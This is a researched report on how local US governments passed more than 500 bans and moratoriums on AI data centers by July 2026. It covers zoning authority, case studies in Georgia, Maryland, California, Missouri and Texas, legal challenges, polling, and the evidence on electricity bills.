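# Local bans on AI data centers in the United States: how they passed 500 in July 2026 and what they changed

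## What a local data center ban is and who can pass one

A local data center ban is a rule by which an American town, city or county halts or forbids the construction of data centers, the buildings full of servers that store data and, increasingly, train and run AI models. The Information counted around 300 such bans in late June 2026 and more than 500 in July, according to an August article in The Next Web, *Nvidia stopped funding the AI boom alone, Saudi banks cannot fund theirs*. The article concluded that capital and consent had replaced chips as the limit on building AI infrastructure.

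### What a data center needs from its surroundings

A data center holds servers, storage and networking equipment, and the power and cooling systems that keep them running. AI models run on densely packed chips that draw far more electricity than ordinary office servers, and nearly all of it turns into heat that the cooling system has to remove. Local Progress' *No Buildout for Billionaires*, a guide for local officials who want to restrict the industry, uses "hyperscale" for facilities above 100 megawatts (MW), which it equates to the demand of 80,000 homes.

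Project Sail is an example of a large data center campus, planned for a wooded site in Coweta County, Georgia, about 45 miles southwest of downtown Atlanta. Its nine buildings would cover 4.34 million square feet on 829 acres and need about 900 MW, close to the output of a nuclear reactor, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Coweta County approves massive 'Project Sail' data center*. The developer, the warehouse company Prologis, puts the cost at $17 billion. Most of that would go to equipment. Economic Impact Group's *Fiscal Impact Analysis* (2025), which Prologis commissioned, lists $174 million of real property and an initial $1.75 billion of equipment for each building.

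The site was chosen because it is near Plant Yates, a Georgia Power generating station whose transmission lines are already in place. The data center would also need water, though less than many people assume. Chattahoochee Riverkeeper's *Coweta County Project Sail Data Center FAQ* (2026) gives 300,000 gallons a day at full buildout, of which 100,000 would evaporate and the rest would go to the county's sewers. Water use depends on the cooling design. Georgia Water Planning, a state program, lists requests in metro Atlanta of up to 9 million gallons a day for evaporative cooling, and typically 5,000 to 50,000 for closed-loop systems, which recirculate the same water.

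### Who approves what

Developers usually seek land use approval first. If a site is not zoned for industry, the developer asks the county board or city council to rezone it, then submits a site plan that shows buildings, roads and drainage. Coweta's commissioners voted 3 to 2 on April 7, 2026, to rezone the Project Sail land from Rural Conservation to Industrial, with 17 conditions. These include requirements that the developer build two roundabouts and restore the land if the campus stops operating for a year. Georgia also requires a state infrastructure review of projects this large.

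After a rezoning, a data center still needs smaller approvals, and a local government can hold up the project at any of these steps. When LaGrange, Georgia, paused data centers in September 2025, its resolution covered rezonings, special land-use permits, permits to clear land and to build, business licenses, and the certificates that allow finished buildings to be occupied, the Atlanta station WSB-TV reported.

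The local water utility then has to commit drinking water and sewer capacity. State environmental agencies issue most air permits, which a data center needs for its diesel backup generators and any on-site gas turbines. In many states, these agencies also license large withdrawals from rivers and aquifers. Texas has issued air permits for a single complex of data centers and gas plants rated at 7.65 gigawatts, according to Local Progress.

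The electric utility provides the grid connection. It studies whether its lines and substations can carry the new load and charges the developer for some or all of the upgrades. A state commission usually oversees the terms. Utilities can also impose their own moratoriums, and AEP Ohio had one on new data center connections until July 2025, according to *Bans and Moratoriums*, a policy guide from the AI Now Institute, a research group that favors such measures.

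The federal government has much less to approve. A developer who fills wetlands or streams generally needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, and the Federal Aviation Administration reviews tall structures near airports, but a project on dry private land may need no federal permit. The steps also do not always happen in order, and developers often talk to the electric utility before they ask for a rezoning. Local Progress notes that developers pursue several sites at once because they expect some to fail.

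### The kinds of local ban

**Moratoriums.** Coweta County's moratorium is fairly typical. In April 2025 the county approved Project Peach, a $1 billion data center, with 27 conditions that commissioners had to settle without any existing data center rules. On May 6 they voted unanimously to stop data center rezonings and permits for 180 days while staff wrote rules. Commissioner Bill McKenzie, who supported the pause, told colleagues he was "not against data centers, in the least" but wanted them in industrial areas, WSB-TV reported. The county extended the pause shortly before it ran out and adopted an ordinance on December 16. Project Sail, the main project the moratorium had delayed, won its rezoning under the new rules less than four months later.

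*Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) describes most moratoriums as pauses while officials write development standards. The inventory *Georgia Moratoria* (2026) lists 24 measures in that state as of April 2026, most of them for 60 to 180 days. Ten were no longer in force in their original form. Four of those appear to have lapsed, and Jones County had to start over because it had given defective public notice. Newton County replaced its moratorium with a longer one. Athens-Clarke County, Coweta County and the city of Social Circle adopted rules that still allow data centers. Only the city of Fayetteville adopted a permanent ban.

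Moratoriums differ just as much in the size of the facilities they cover. Montgomery County, Maryland, set a threshold of 25 MW for its 18-month pause, according to S&P Global (2026). Mattoon, Illinois, set its threshold at 21,780 square feet, about half an acre, and applied it up to 1.5 miles outside the city limits, where the city also has zoning authority. The City of Mattoon's *City Council Passes Data Center Moratorium* notes that this is small compared with a hyperscale project. A national count can therefore include very different restrictions.

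**Permanent bans.** As of March 2026, Fayetteville's ordinance prohibits new data centers in every zoning district of the city. Such bans seem to be uncommon. The National League of Cities found at least 76 local governments that had tried to adopt moratoriums or bans, but only three with permanent bans in force: Marshall County, Indiana; Monterey Park, California; and St. Charles, Missouri. The list is not exhaustive, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026), and it omits Fayetteville.

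**Size caps.** Groton, Connecticut, used to treat a data center as a "telecommunication facility", which needed only site plan approval. Then developers proposed two buildings of 250,000 square feet each. In June 2022 the town's planning commission imposed a one-year moratorium on applications for data centers over 5,000 square feet, a threshold meant to spare the servers at town hall and in small businesses, according to CT Examiner's *Groton Approves One-Year Moratorium on Data Centers* (2022). The permanent rules of 2023 raised the limit to 12,500 square feet. The commission had surveyed local companies and found that the largest in-house data center, Pfizer's, took up about 12,000 square feet, Data Center Dynamics reported. The cap thus protects existing employers but shuts out the data center industry's much larger buildings, such as those of Project Sail, which would average almost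 40 times the limit.

**Setback and noise rules** allow data centers that meet certain conditions, and some press counts of restrictions include them. Coweta's ordinance requires a 300-foot buffer. A 2026 rule text from Rush County, Indiana, limits noise at the property line to 60 decibels by day, roughly the level of conversation, and 45 at night. It confines backup generator tests to weekday working hours, with 48 hours' notice to adjacent property owners. A strict enough rule can work as a ban. Groton's 2023 regulations also forbid evaporative cooling and require 1,500 feet between one data center's property and the next.

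**Refusal of utility service.** The University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory plan a $1.2 billion computing center in Ypsilanti Township, near Detroit. Public universities in Michigan are exempt from local zoning, so the township could not use zoning to block the project. At the township's request, the Ypsilanti Community Utilities Authority voted in April 2026 not to commit water or sewer service to large and mid-size data centers for 12 months while it studies its capacity.

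Township Supervisor Brenda Stumbo, who also sits on the authority's board, said that two large data centers could take all the spare capacity. The figures Planet Detroit reported suggest they would take about a third. The university's center could use up to 500,000 gallons a day and a second project nearby 1 million, compared with an estimated 4 to 5 million gallons a day of unused wastewater capacity. However, the authority's wastewater plan dates from 2018, and its director says it needs updating.

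The township board added a 180-day halt on new electrical infrastructure in August, 404 Media reported, and the data center will need new substations. The university has not given up. In November its regents approved up to $785 million in construction costs, and township officials promised to keep fighting by every legal means, according to Allnutt (2026), in *‘We don't want your community benefits’*.

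Voters can sometimes overrule their officials by referendum. Georgia's constitution lets citizens of a county bring its decisions to a public vote, and in counties of more than 50,000 people the petition needs signatures from 10% of registered voters. In Coweta County, opponents of Project Sail needed 10,971. Election officials had certified 11,065 by November 20, 2026, with more still to check, and a probate judge set a special election for January 12, 2027. The measure would undo the project's rezoning. It would also prohibit data centers throughout the unincorporated county, even on land already zoned for industry (White-Stevens, 2026, *Will Coweta Outlaw All Data Centers?*), which goes well beyond anything the commissioners considered in 2025.

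### Where the power comes from and where it stops

American local governments get their zoning power from their state, which grants it by statute or in its constitution and sets the procedure for using it. That is why a faulty public notice could undo Jones County's rules. A state can also take back some of this power. West Virginia did so for data centers in 2025, and a similar bill failed in New Hampshire in May 2026, according to Mural (2026), in *Harvard scholar*. A state can also impose a halt itself, as New York did in July 2026.

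Texas gives its cities zoning power but gives its counties very little. Counties typically cannot block development, so developers increasingly choose rural land outside city limits, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. In 2023, a county asked the state attorney general's office whether it could ban solar farms. The office answered that no statute gave counties that specific authority, and that their powers over roads and public health probably would not allow a ban. The Texas Tribune's *Texas counties don’t have the power to ban solar farms* (2023) also quotes a lawyer for solar opponents who pointed out that such opinions are not binding.

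Supporters of a data center moratorium in Hood County, Texas, southwest of Fort Worth, relied on a section of the state's Local Government Code that they read as allowing rules to protect the watershed of Lake Granbury. Two state legislators replied that counties have no constitutional authority to pass a moratorium and asked the attorney general to investigate any county that tried to pass one, according to Texas Policy Research's *Is the State Sovereign?*. The county commissioners voted the proposal down twice in February 2026 and asked the attorney general whether they had the power to pass it.

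Hill County, which appears to have been the first Texas county to pass a data center moratorium, replaced it in June with a checklist of requirements for developers, Goldenstein (2026) reported in *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit*. A company had sued for $100 million, arguing that the county lacked the authority to pass the moratorium. Texas counties can still review individual plans. In July a judge dismissed a suit that sought automatic approval of two projects in Hood County, and the county continued to review them, according to Rivas Valenzuela (2026) in *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers*.

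Even where a local government has zoning power, a landowner may argue that a ban takes property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. The leading case on temporary halts is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2002. A regional agency had stopped most building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a land-use plan. Landowners cited an earlier ruling that a rule removing all economic use of land is automatically a taking, and argued that they had lost all use of their land for those 32 months.

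The court refused, by 6 votes to 3, to consider that period in isolation, because the land would regain its value once the halt ended. It also reasoned that if governments had to pay for every delay, officials would either abandon planning pauses or rush their decisions. Courts must instead weigh the circumstances of each case, including the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the length of the halt. The majority suggested, however, that moratoriums of more than a year might deserve special skepticism.

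Data center moratoriums look fairly safe by this standard because most last a year or less and usually leave the owner free to farm the land or build something else on it. But a town with a good legal case can still be unable to afford its defense. Texas Standard's *Rural Texas counties trying to regulate data centers face legal threats* describes a Michigan town that limited data centers, came under legal pressure from a developer and agreed to a settlement that let the facility go ahead. *Gibraltar faces data center developer lawsuit after city passes moratorium* (Allnutt, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the developers of a 100 MW project sued another Michigan city, Gibraltar, over its moratorium.

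Developers with projects already under way can also claim vested rights, the principle that a government may not change the rules for a developer who has progressed far enough under the old ones. Some states apply the rules in force when the developer submits a complete application, while many require a permit and substantial spending in reliance on it. Local governments often write this protection into their measures. Montgomery County's moratorium applies only to projects without building permits, LaGrange exempted a data center already under development, and a moratorium ordinance on the City of Savannah's agenda includes a vested rights provision.

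A moratorium that a town passes in response to one project may therefore apply only to later ones. Coweta faced this possibility in 2025, because the request to rezone the Project Sail land predated the moratorium. A county spokesperson said that the developers could claim vested rights if the state's infrastructure review finished before the moratorium ended, and that county lawyers would then have to assess the claim, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025). The question of vested rights could return if voters repeal the rezoning in January 2027. A rezoning alone usually protects a developer less than a building permit does, so Prologis's claim may depend largely on what it has built or spent by then.

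## From the first moratoriums to 300 bans, 2023 to June 2026

The Information's tally of local bans starts in 2023, when Groton, Connecticut, replaced its one-year moratorium with a permanent size cap. Few places followed at first. *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) reports that local governments passed the vast majority of the measures in 2026, and that they were concentrated in the Midwest and South.

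The early cases were scattered, and the Rockefeller Institute, a policy research center in New York State, names Peculiar, Missouri, and Bangor, Maine, alongside Groton. A cluster then formed in Georgia. Coweta County paused data centers in May 2025 and LaGrange did so in September, and by April 2026 there had been 24 such measures in the state. Atlanta and Palmetto were among the Georgia cities that approved bans in early 2026, according to *Map Shows Where Data Center Bans Could Strike Next*, a Newsweek story republished by the Miami Herald.

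In the four disputes below, residents won a pause, a permanent ban, four council seats and a moratorium that lasted 23 days.

### Prince George's County, Maryland

Prince George's County, which borders Washington, had no data centers in late 2024. Some officials wanted them for the tax revenue, and that November the county council considered a bill to allow them under the zoning rules. A majority voted to hold the bill back. Council member Wala Blegay argued that the extra revenue would be "not a windfall". Council Chair Jolene Ivey expected the county to pass the bill eventually, but first wanted to secure enough electricity without burdening homeowners, according to WTOP's *Why Prince George’s Co. voted against data centers — for now* (2024).

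In March 2024 the county had cleared plans for a large data center on the site of the vacant Landover Mall, and by September 2025 more than 20,000 people had signed a petition to halt it, The Diamondback (2025) reported. On September 15, County Executive Aisha Braveboy signed an order delaying data center approvals until the end of the year. The council voted unanimously the next day for a 180-day pause. Both acted while the county's budget was severely strained and officials saw data center taxes as a huge boon, according to WTOP's *Amid uproar, Prince George’s County putting new data center development on pause* (2025).

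In its final report in November, a county task force recommended more community input, zoning that keeps data centers away from neighborhoods, and community benefit agreements, in which a developer promises money or services to local people. Inside Climate News' *Maryland County Adopts a Two-year Moratorium on Data Center Development* traces the council's two-year moratorium in July 2026 to the task force's work. The president of the county's Chamber of Commerce told the council that it had already spent "an enormous amount of time" on the issue and that two years was too long, The Banner reported. One council member voted no because of the length, and others abstained.

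The longer moratorium on large data centers may not affect the Landover project, which the residents who signed the petition were protesting. According to Nature Forward, a group that campaigns against the project, the moratorium stops applications only at the subdivision and site plan stages. The Landover developer got subdivision approval in 2024, and the county's rules exempt the project from a detailed site plan.

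### Monterey Park, California

Monterey Park is a city of about 60,000 people east of downtown Los Angeles. The investment firm HMC StratCap wanted to build a data center of about 250,000 square feet in a business park there, less than 500 feet from the nearest home. The project would have needed about 50 MW at its peak, half of Local Progress's minimum for a hyperscale data center.

The campaign against it began in November 2025, when someone asked about the proposal in a group chat that residents used to monitor immigration raids, and nobody there had heard of it. Two members, Hrag Balian and Emily Chu, a married couple with backgrounds in technology, read more than a thousand pages of project documents and calculated that the data center would triple the city's power use. They went to a public hearing and found the council chambers empty, according to Resilience's *The ripple effects of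 organizing against data centers* (2026).

They joined with San Gabriel Valley Progressive Action, an activist group that already had a network of volunteers. Over the next two months the campaign collected thousands of signatures, canvassed in Spanish and Chinese, and held dozens of teach-ins, where organizers explained the project and how to give public comment. On January 21, 2026, hundreds of people came to a council meeting that ran past midnight. Many were angry that city planners had been handling the proposal for about two years and residents had only just found out. According to LAist's *How Monterey Park residents pushed back on a data center*, council member Elizabeth Yang, whose position had not been known, told them that her mother lived within a mile of the site and that she would oppose it. The council unanimously passed a 45-day moratorium and told staff to draft a permanent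 ban.

On March 4 the council extended the moratorium to January 2027, ordered work on an ordinance banning data centers and put a separate ban on the June ballot. City Attorney Karl Berger called this a "belt, suspenders and girdle approach". The developer, HMC StratCap, had threatened to sue, and one of its executives said it had bought the land in December 2024 after the city gave assurances that a data center was viable there. According to LAist's *Monterey Park moves to ban data centers*, Berger replied that the company did not appear to have vested rights, because it had filed an application but the city had not yet scheduled a hearing on it. HMC StratCap withdrew its application that month, and the council later passed the ordinances.

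Voters approved the ballot measure on June 2 by 10,321 to 1,362, or 88%, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers*. Many reports give 86%, from an early count. The vote would have been closer in a contested campaign, but the developer had left and nobody formally opposed the measure. The measure's main legal effect is that a future council cannot lift the ban without another public vote.

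The City of Monterey Park's *Resolution No. 2026-R5* (2026) and its companion resolution set no minimum size. They cover any "dedicated space within a building" that houses a large group of networked computers for storing and processing large amounts of data. What counts as large is open to dispute, whereas Groton's cap doesn't affect the server rooms of local employers.

### Festus, Missouri

Festus, a city of 12,000 people half an hour south of St. Louis, was considering a much larger proposal. CRG, the development arm of the construction company Clayco, planned a $6 billion data center on 360 acres but had not named a company to operate it. City Administrator Greg Camp called the expected revenue a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity.

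Residents objected both to the data center and to how the city dealt with CRG. They said officials had negotiated out of public view, and they often cited records, released after a records request, in which officials called the opposition group "uneducated". On March 30, 2026, after a raucous meeting in the town's gym, the council approved a development agreement 6 to 2.

Eight days later, voters removed all four council members who were up for reelection. None of the four got more than 35% of the vote, according to KMOX's *Festus Voters Oust Councilmen Amidst Data Center Fight*. *Missouri town fires half its city council over data center deal* (Tomich, 2026) reported that turnout surged. Brian Wehner, one of the four, had voted against the March 30 agreement but had supported earlier steps. In KCUR's *Voters in a Missouri town ousted every incumbent council member* (2026), Dan Moore, one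 of the winners, attributed the result to transparency, the project itself and a feeling that the council ignored complaints.

Other places voted the same day. KCUR (2026) reported that voters in Independence, at the other end of Missouri, ousted council members who had supported tax breaks for a data center. The mayor of Pacific, another town near St. Louis with a disputed proposal, also lost her seat. Voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where Oracle and OpenAI are building a $15 billion campus, passed a referendum to restrict future projects.

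The Festus project still went ahead. The election had replaced only half of the eight-member council, and Mayor Sam Richards, who had called the opponents a vocal minority, remained in office. According to KCUR's *Data center opponents in a Missouri town file to recall mayor* (2026), opponents filed petitions in May to recall him and three council members, a process that required signatures from 25% of registered voters in the relevant city or ward. In June, the council voted not to hold the recall elections, the local newspaper group Leader Publications reported.

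CRG then presented a design smaller than the city's ordinance allows, with wider setbacks and closed-loop cooling. In August, a council majority approved more annexations of land for the project (Carbery, 2026, *Festus approves more data center-related annexations*). In September, it approved an engineering agreement for the necessary water system improvements. Opponents are now relying on a lawsuit to invalidate the March 30 vote, with a hearing set for December 10, 2026 (Carbery, *Data center summary judgment hearing set*).

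### Hill County, Texas

In early 2026, officials in Hill County, about 55 miles south of Fort Worth, did not know how many data centers developers were planning there, because Texas does not require developers to tell the county. County Judge Shane Brassell, who heads the county's government, knew of at least eight, mostly from hearing which farmers had sold their land. Officials learned of more when the county published an agenda that included a moratorium and companies called to object. One commissioner took such calls as late as 10 p.m. the night before the vote, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported.

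Residents spoke for nearly four hours at the May 12 meeting. They worried about water, fires in areas with only volunteer fire departments, and the loss of farmland to industrial projects, which had already begun with solar farms. County Attorney David Holmes warned that the county had no authority to pass a moratorium and that even Texas cities, which have more power, may impose only two moratoriums of three months each. The commissioners split 2 to 2. One commissioner who voted no also wanted to stop data centers but thought the measure illegal. Brassell broke the tie in favor, and both he and the moratorium's sponsor called the vote a "line in the sand", according to Lakelander (2026).

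The order lasted up to a year and applied only in unincorporated parts of the county. It covered new data centers over 1,000 square feet, as well as large battery storage and power generation projects. It exempted projects already under construction, including one on a 2,000-acre site near the town of Hubbard.

RCM Hill, a company with contracts to buy more than 800 acres, sued in federal court on May 27. It argued that the moratorium threatened its ability to meet the state's requirements for requesting a grid connection, and that the county had taken its property rights without compensation. The commissioners repealed the moratorium unanimously on June 4, 23 days after passing it, and replaced it with a checklist.

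No court had ruled on the county's authority by then. Robert Paterson, a land use specialist at the University of Texas at Austin, had thought the county was on "good grounds" because the pause was temporary and officials had cited public health and safety. *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, treats the quick repeal as support for the company's view that counties lack the power to stop projects altogether, but it also warns developers that the checklist can still slow a project and raise its cost. Brassell told Goldenstein (2026) that he considered the moratorium a success because it had given the county time and some of the less honest developers had left.

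### The spring of 2026 and how the moratorium spread

Hill County was one of many places that acted that spring. In Lysander, New York, the town board responded to a proposed 300 MW data center by passing a six-month moratorium on May 7, at a meeting attended by more than 350 residents. Denver adopted a one-year pause, and Oklahoma City adopted one lasting until the end of 2026. Tulsa and several Illinois cities also passed moratoriums. At the end of May, Huron County, Michigan, approved a three-year moratorium, well past the length at which the Supreme Court's *Tahoe-Sierra* opinion suggested courts should become more skeptical.

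The Information's *The 300-Plus Bans and Moratoriums Threatening the U.S. Data Center Boom* appeared in late June. Other trackers listed far fewer bans and moratoriums around the same time.

Moratoriums spread quickly partly because a town can copy one with little work. The AI Now Institute presents the Groton, Coweta and Prince George's measures as strong examples in its online toolkit. Its *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)* recommends at least 180 days, to give officials time to notify and involve residents. The examples are useful models for passing a moratorium but weaker evidence that one stops data centers, because Coweta approved Project Sail under the rules it wrote during its moratorium.

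Public trackers probably helped too, because they let officials and campaigners find measures from other places. A tracker by the technology hedge fund Interconnected Capital listed 14 new bans from March to April, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans are rapidly multiplying across the US*.

Activists also taught each other directly. Residents of nearby cities had attended Monterey Park's council meetings, and in the spring Baldwin Park, Montebello and El Monte passed moratoriums, while Alhambra banned data centers through its zoning code. Sam Brown Vazquez, who was organizing against a data center at a mall in the City of Industry, held a teach-in modeled on Monterey Park's. Resilience reported that the Monterey Park group gave him blank lawn signs and his first stencil. In April, L.A. TACO's *How to Stop A Data Center in Your Backyard* (2026) brought the organizers' advice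 to a wider audience. But that month Los Angeles County's supervisors discussed a moratorium, lacked the support to pass it, and instead ordered a report on environmental and health effects.

A ban in one town also gives its neighbors a reason to act. The AI Now Institute warns that developers may respond to a local ban by moving to a neighboring district with weaker protections. Clayco's moves in Missouri are consistent with this. In August 2025 the company withdrew a 440-acre project in St. Charles, northwest of St. Louis, after a public outcry. By the end of the year, officials in Festus, south of St. Louis, were promoting a Clayco project there. Developers often pursue several sites at once, though, so Clayco may have been interested in Festus anyway.

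The City of Industry, Vernon, Santa Fe Springs and Commerce, all near Monterey Park, moved to attract data centers with faster permits and tax incentives, according to *voters in Monterey Park ban data centers* (2026). Industry and Vernon have only about 300 residents each, so most people who live close enough to object cannot vote there.

Legal risk was the main obstacle to more county bans in Texas. Brassell said many other county judges had told him they were waiting for someone else to go first. The lawsuit against Hill County gave them a reason to keep waiting.

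### State and federal proposals

Because a developer can move to the next town or county, some opponents wanted a statewide or national halt. By February 2026, state legislators had filed more than 300 bills related to data centers in 30 states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers* (2026), although many bills of this kind did not propose a halt. CRE Daily's *Fourteen States Debate Data Center Bans Amid Local Pushback* reports that 14 states were considering bans. CoStar reported that Maine, Georgia and New York were among the states exploring moratoriums or tighter controls. No state appears to have imposed a statewide freeze before New York did in July.

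Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed the AI Data Center Moratorium Act on March 25, 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced it with him, according to Commercial Property Executive's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?*. The bill would halt data center construction nationwide until Congress enacts a comprehensive framework for regulating AI. Sanders argued that AI was advancing too fast for Congress and that a pause would let legislators catch up. He also cited data centers' effects on utility bills and the environment.

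The Sanders bill is very different from a local moratorium because of its condition for lifting the halt. The bill has no end date, and a developer could not meet the condition by using less water or paying for its own power lines. Construction would depend on a law about AI that Congress might take years to pass.

Some Republicans also supported federal limits. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the bill, lists Josh Hawley and Nancy Mace among the members of Congress who called for some form of restriction.

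### The case against the bans

Opponents of the bans argued first that towns were giving up money. HMC StratCap had promised Monterey Park more than $5 million a year in tax revenue, or a little over $80 per resident, along with over 200 construction jobs and a public park. Khara Boender of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said the city's vote had signaled that the area was "closed for business" and would send jobs and tax revenue to neighboring areas or other states. The Cato Institute made a similar case nationally, citing an estimate that data center construction could create 4.7 million construction and skilled trade jobs. It is hard to estimate any one town's gain from that total, since construction crews move on and may not live nearby.

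Some in the industry thought the opposition rested on misinformation. Sean Farney, a data center executive at the real estate company JLL, told Commercial Property Executive that people had mistaken ideas about electricity rates and water use, and that AI would create jobs. Many local officials were unsure how data centers would affect their communities and said they needed a pause to study the effects.

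The national argument against the bans was about competition with China. The Trump administration said faster data center construction was essential to staying ahead, and the Cato Institute warned that preventing it could hurt American competitiveness. This objection is strongest against a nationwide halt like the one Sanders proposed. A single town's moratorium makes little difference as long as developers can build elsewhere, but the objection gets stronger as more places block construction.

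The Cato Institute also argued that communities are best able to weigh the drawbacks and benefits of a large project. This is an argument against a federal moratorium, but it also makes it harder to object when a community like Monterey Park votes for a ban.

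## Why residents objected, and what the evidence says about bills, water and jobs

By the spring of 2026, most Americans opposed having an AI data center near them. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 71% of adults in a March 2–18 Gallup survey opposed "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence", including 48% who were strongly opposed. Gallup usually interviews about 1,000 adults for surveys in this series. Only 53% opposed a local nuclear plant in the same survey, and opposition to nuclear plants has never passed 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001. Opposition to data centers was highest in the Midwest (76%) and the South (75%), where the local bans were also concentrated.

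Opposition grew over the following months. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in a survey of 1,320 adults that ended on July 19. Polls for Heatmap News, a climate and energy outlet, show a steeper rise, from 42% in August 2025 to 71% in May 2026, according to Pluribus News (2026). Heatmap's figure was 75% by mid-August, according to TechRadar (2026). The newest poll, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, came out on November 23. Its figure may be lower only because the pollster and question were different.

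The level of opposition depends heavily on the answers a poll offers. A quarter of Annenberg's respondents neither supported nor opposed a local data center, an option that Gallup's question did not include. The result most favorable to data centers comes from Milltown Partners, a communications firm that advises AI labs. Its May survey of 6,872 registered voters found 38% in support and 34% opposed, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), but 49% supported a moratorium on new construction and 16% opposed one.

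*How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (Gramlich, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a January Pew Research Center survey of 8,512 adults, people who had heard or read a lot about data centers were more negative about them on every topic. The survey described data centers as buildings of computer equipment that power streaming, AI, online banking and other services. The finding does not fit well with the view of some in the industry that opposition rests on misinformation. But people who have heard a lot are not necessarily well informed, and much of what people hear comes from news about local fights.

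Pew asked the questions again from July 20 to August 9, surveying 10,548 adults. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports an increase on all five topics.

| Share who say data centers are mostly bad for | January, heard a little | January, heard a lot | January, all adults | August, all adults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The environment | 48% | 63% | 39% | 54% |
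| Home energy costs | 42% | 67% | 38% | 50% |
| Quality of life nearby | 35% | 51% | 30% | 49% |
| Local jobs | 16% | 26% | 15% | 24% |
| Local tax revenue | 13% | 23% | 12% | 21% |

Some of the rise could come from more people learning that data centers exist. In January a quarter of adults had heard nothing about them, and Pew's totals for all adults include those people.

Polls differ on which complaint matters most. When Gallup let opponents answer in their own words, 18% mentioned water and 18% mentioned energy use. When Issues & Insights (2026) gave people a list, 37% chose higher electricity costs as their top concern and 13% chose water.

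The evidence best supports the complaints about tax breaks, permanent jobs and secrecy, which apply to many large projects. Higher bills, strained water supplies, noise and air pollution are problems in some places. Little evidence supports the beliefs that data centers had raised electricity rates nationwide by 2024 or that they use a large share of the country's water.

### Electricity bills

A household's electricity rate covers the power its utility generates or buys, payments that keep enough power plants available, and the cost of power lines and substations. A state commission adds up a regulated utility's operating costs and an approved return on its plants and lines, then divides the total among customers. A data center adds to that total but also pays part of it, because it buys a great deal of electricity.

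Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on plants and lines and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh). Its fixed costs are 10 cents per kWh. A new data center then uses 2 billion kWh a year, which is about 230 MW running nonstop. If the existing system can serve it, the utility spreads the same $1 billion over 12 billion kWh, and the fixed cost falls to 8.3 cents per kWh. If the utility has to spend another $200 million a year on new plants and lines, the fixed cost stays at 10 cents. If it has to spend more than that, other customers pay more, unless regulators charge the excess to the data center.

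The clearest evidence of higher costs comes from PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 Mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and the District of Columbia. PJM forecasts peak demand, normally three years ahead, and holds a capacity auction in which power plants offer to be available. All of them receive the same price. When forecast demand grows faster than supply, PJM pays more for every plant, including old ones whose costs have not changed. Utilities and other electricity suppliers pass the charge on to their customers.

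The price for the year that began in June 2024 was $28.92 per megawatt of capacity per day. It rose to $269.92 for the next year and reached $325 in the July 2026 auction, which covers the year from June 2028, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). That was the highest price the auction rules allowed, and it would have been higher without the cap.

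PJM's independent market monitor attributed $6.3 billion, or 38%, of the $16.4 billion in charges from that auction to data centers, Utility Dive reported. Over four auctions, it attributed $29.4 billion to them, or 46% of the charges. Much of this is for forecast data centers that have not been built. In the December 2025 auction, such data centers accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion attributed to the industry, according to Utility Dive. If developers cancel those projects, customers will have paid for capacity they did not need.

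For a household that accounts for 3 kilowatts of peak demand, the price increase from $28.92 to $325 would raise the yearly capacity charge from about $32 to $356, which is about $27 more a month. If data centers caused 38% of the $356, their share would be about $11 a month. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the $6.3 billion pays for capacity that the data centers will use and be billed for. PJM (2026) notes that the auction total overstates what customers pay, since many suppliers own power plants or have contracts at other prices.

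These capacity charges are spread across the region, so a local ban does little to prevent them. If a Maryland county turns away a data center and the developer builds in Ohio instead, the county's residents pay the same charges.

Most national studies of the years before 2025 linked data center growth to lower electricity prices. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimated that data center growth from 2019 to 2024 cut average residential rates by about 6%. Two of the three authors work at EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electric utilities.

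A simple comparison of states could mislead, because developers may choose states where power is already cheap. To estimate data centers' effect on electricity prices, the study therefore used the length of interstate highway that a 1947 federal plan laid out in each state. Companies later ran fiber-optic cable along the interstates, and data centers need fiber, so states with more planned highway attracted more data centers. The plan should have little other effect on today's electricity prices once the analysis accounts for population and economic output.

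The highway plan predicts data center growth only weakly, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. A test designed for weak predictors still rejected the hypothesis that data centers had raised rates. Other work using simpler methods reaches similar conclusions. ESIG's *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026), a set of conference slides, shows that prices tended to fall in states where demand grew, and that having many data centers did not change the pattern. However, a Georgia Tech working paper found a small average increase in rates across some counties after their first data center arrived, according to E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026).

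These findings are compatible with the market monitor's. The EPRI data end in 2024, and customers began paying the higher PJM capacity prices in June 2025. Before then, much of the grid had spare capacity. Watten and colleagues warn that shortages of turbines and transformers could reverse the effect, and that their results may not apply to the much larger AI data centers now under development.

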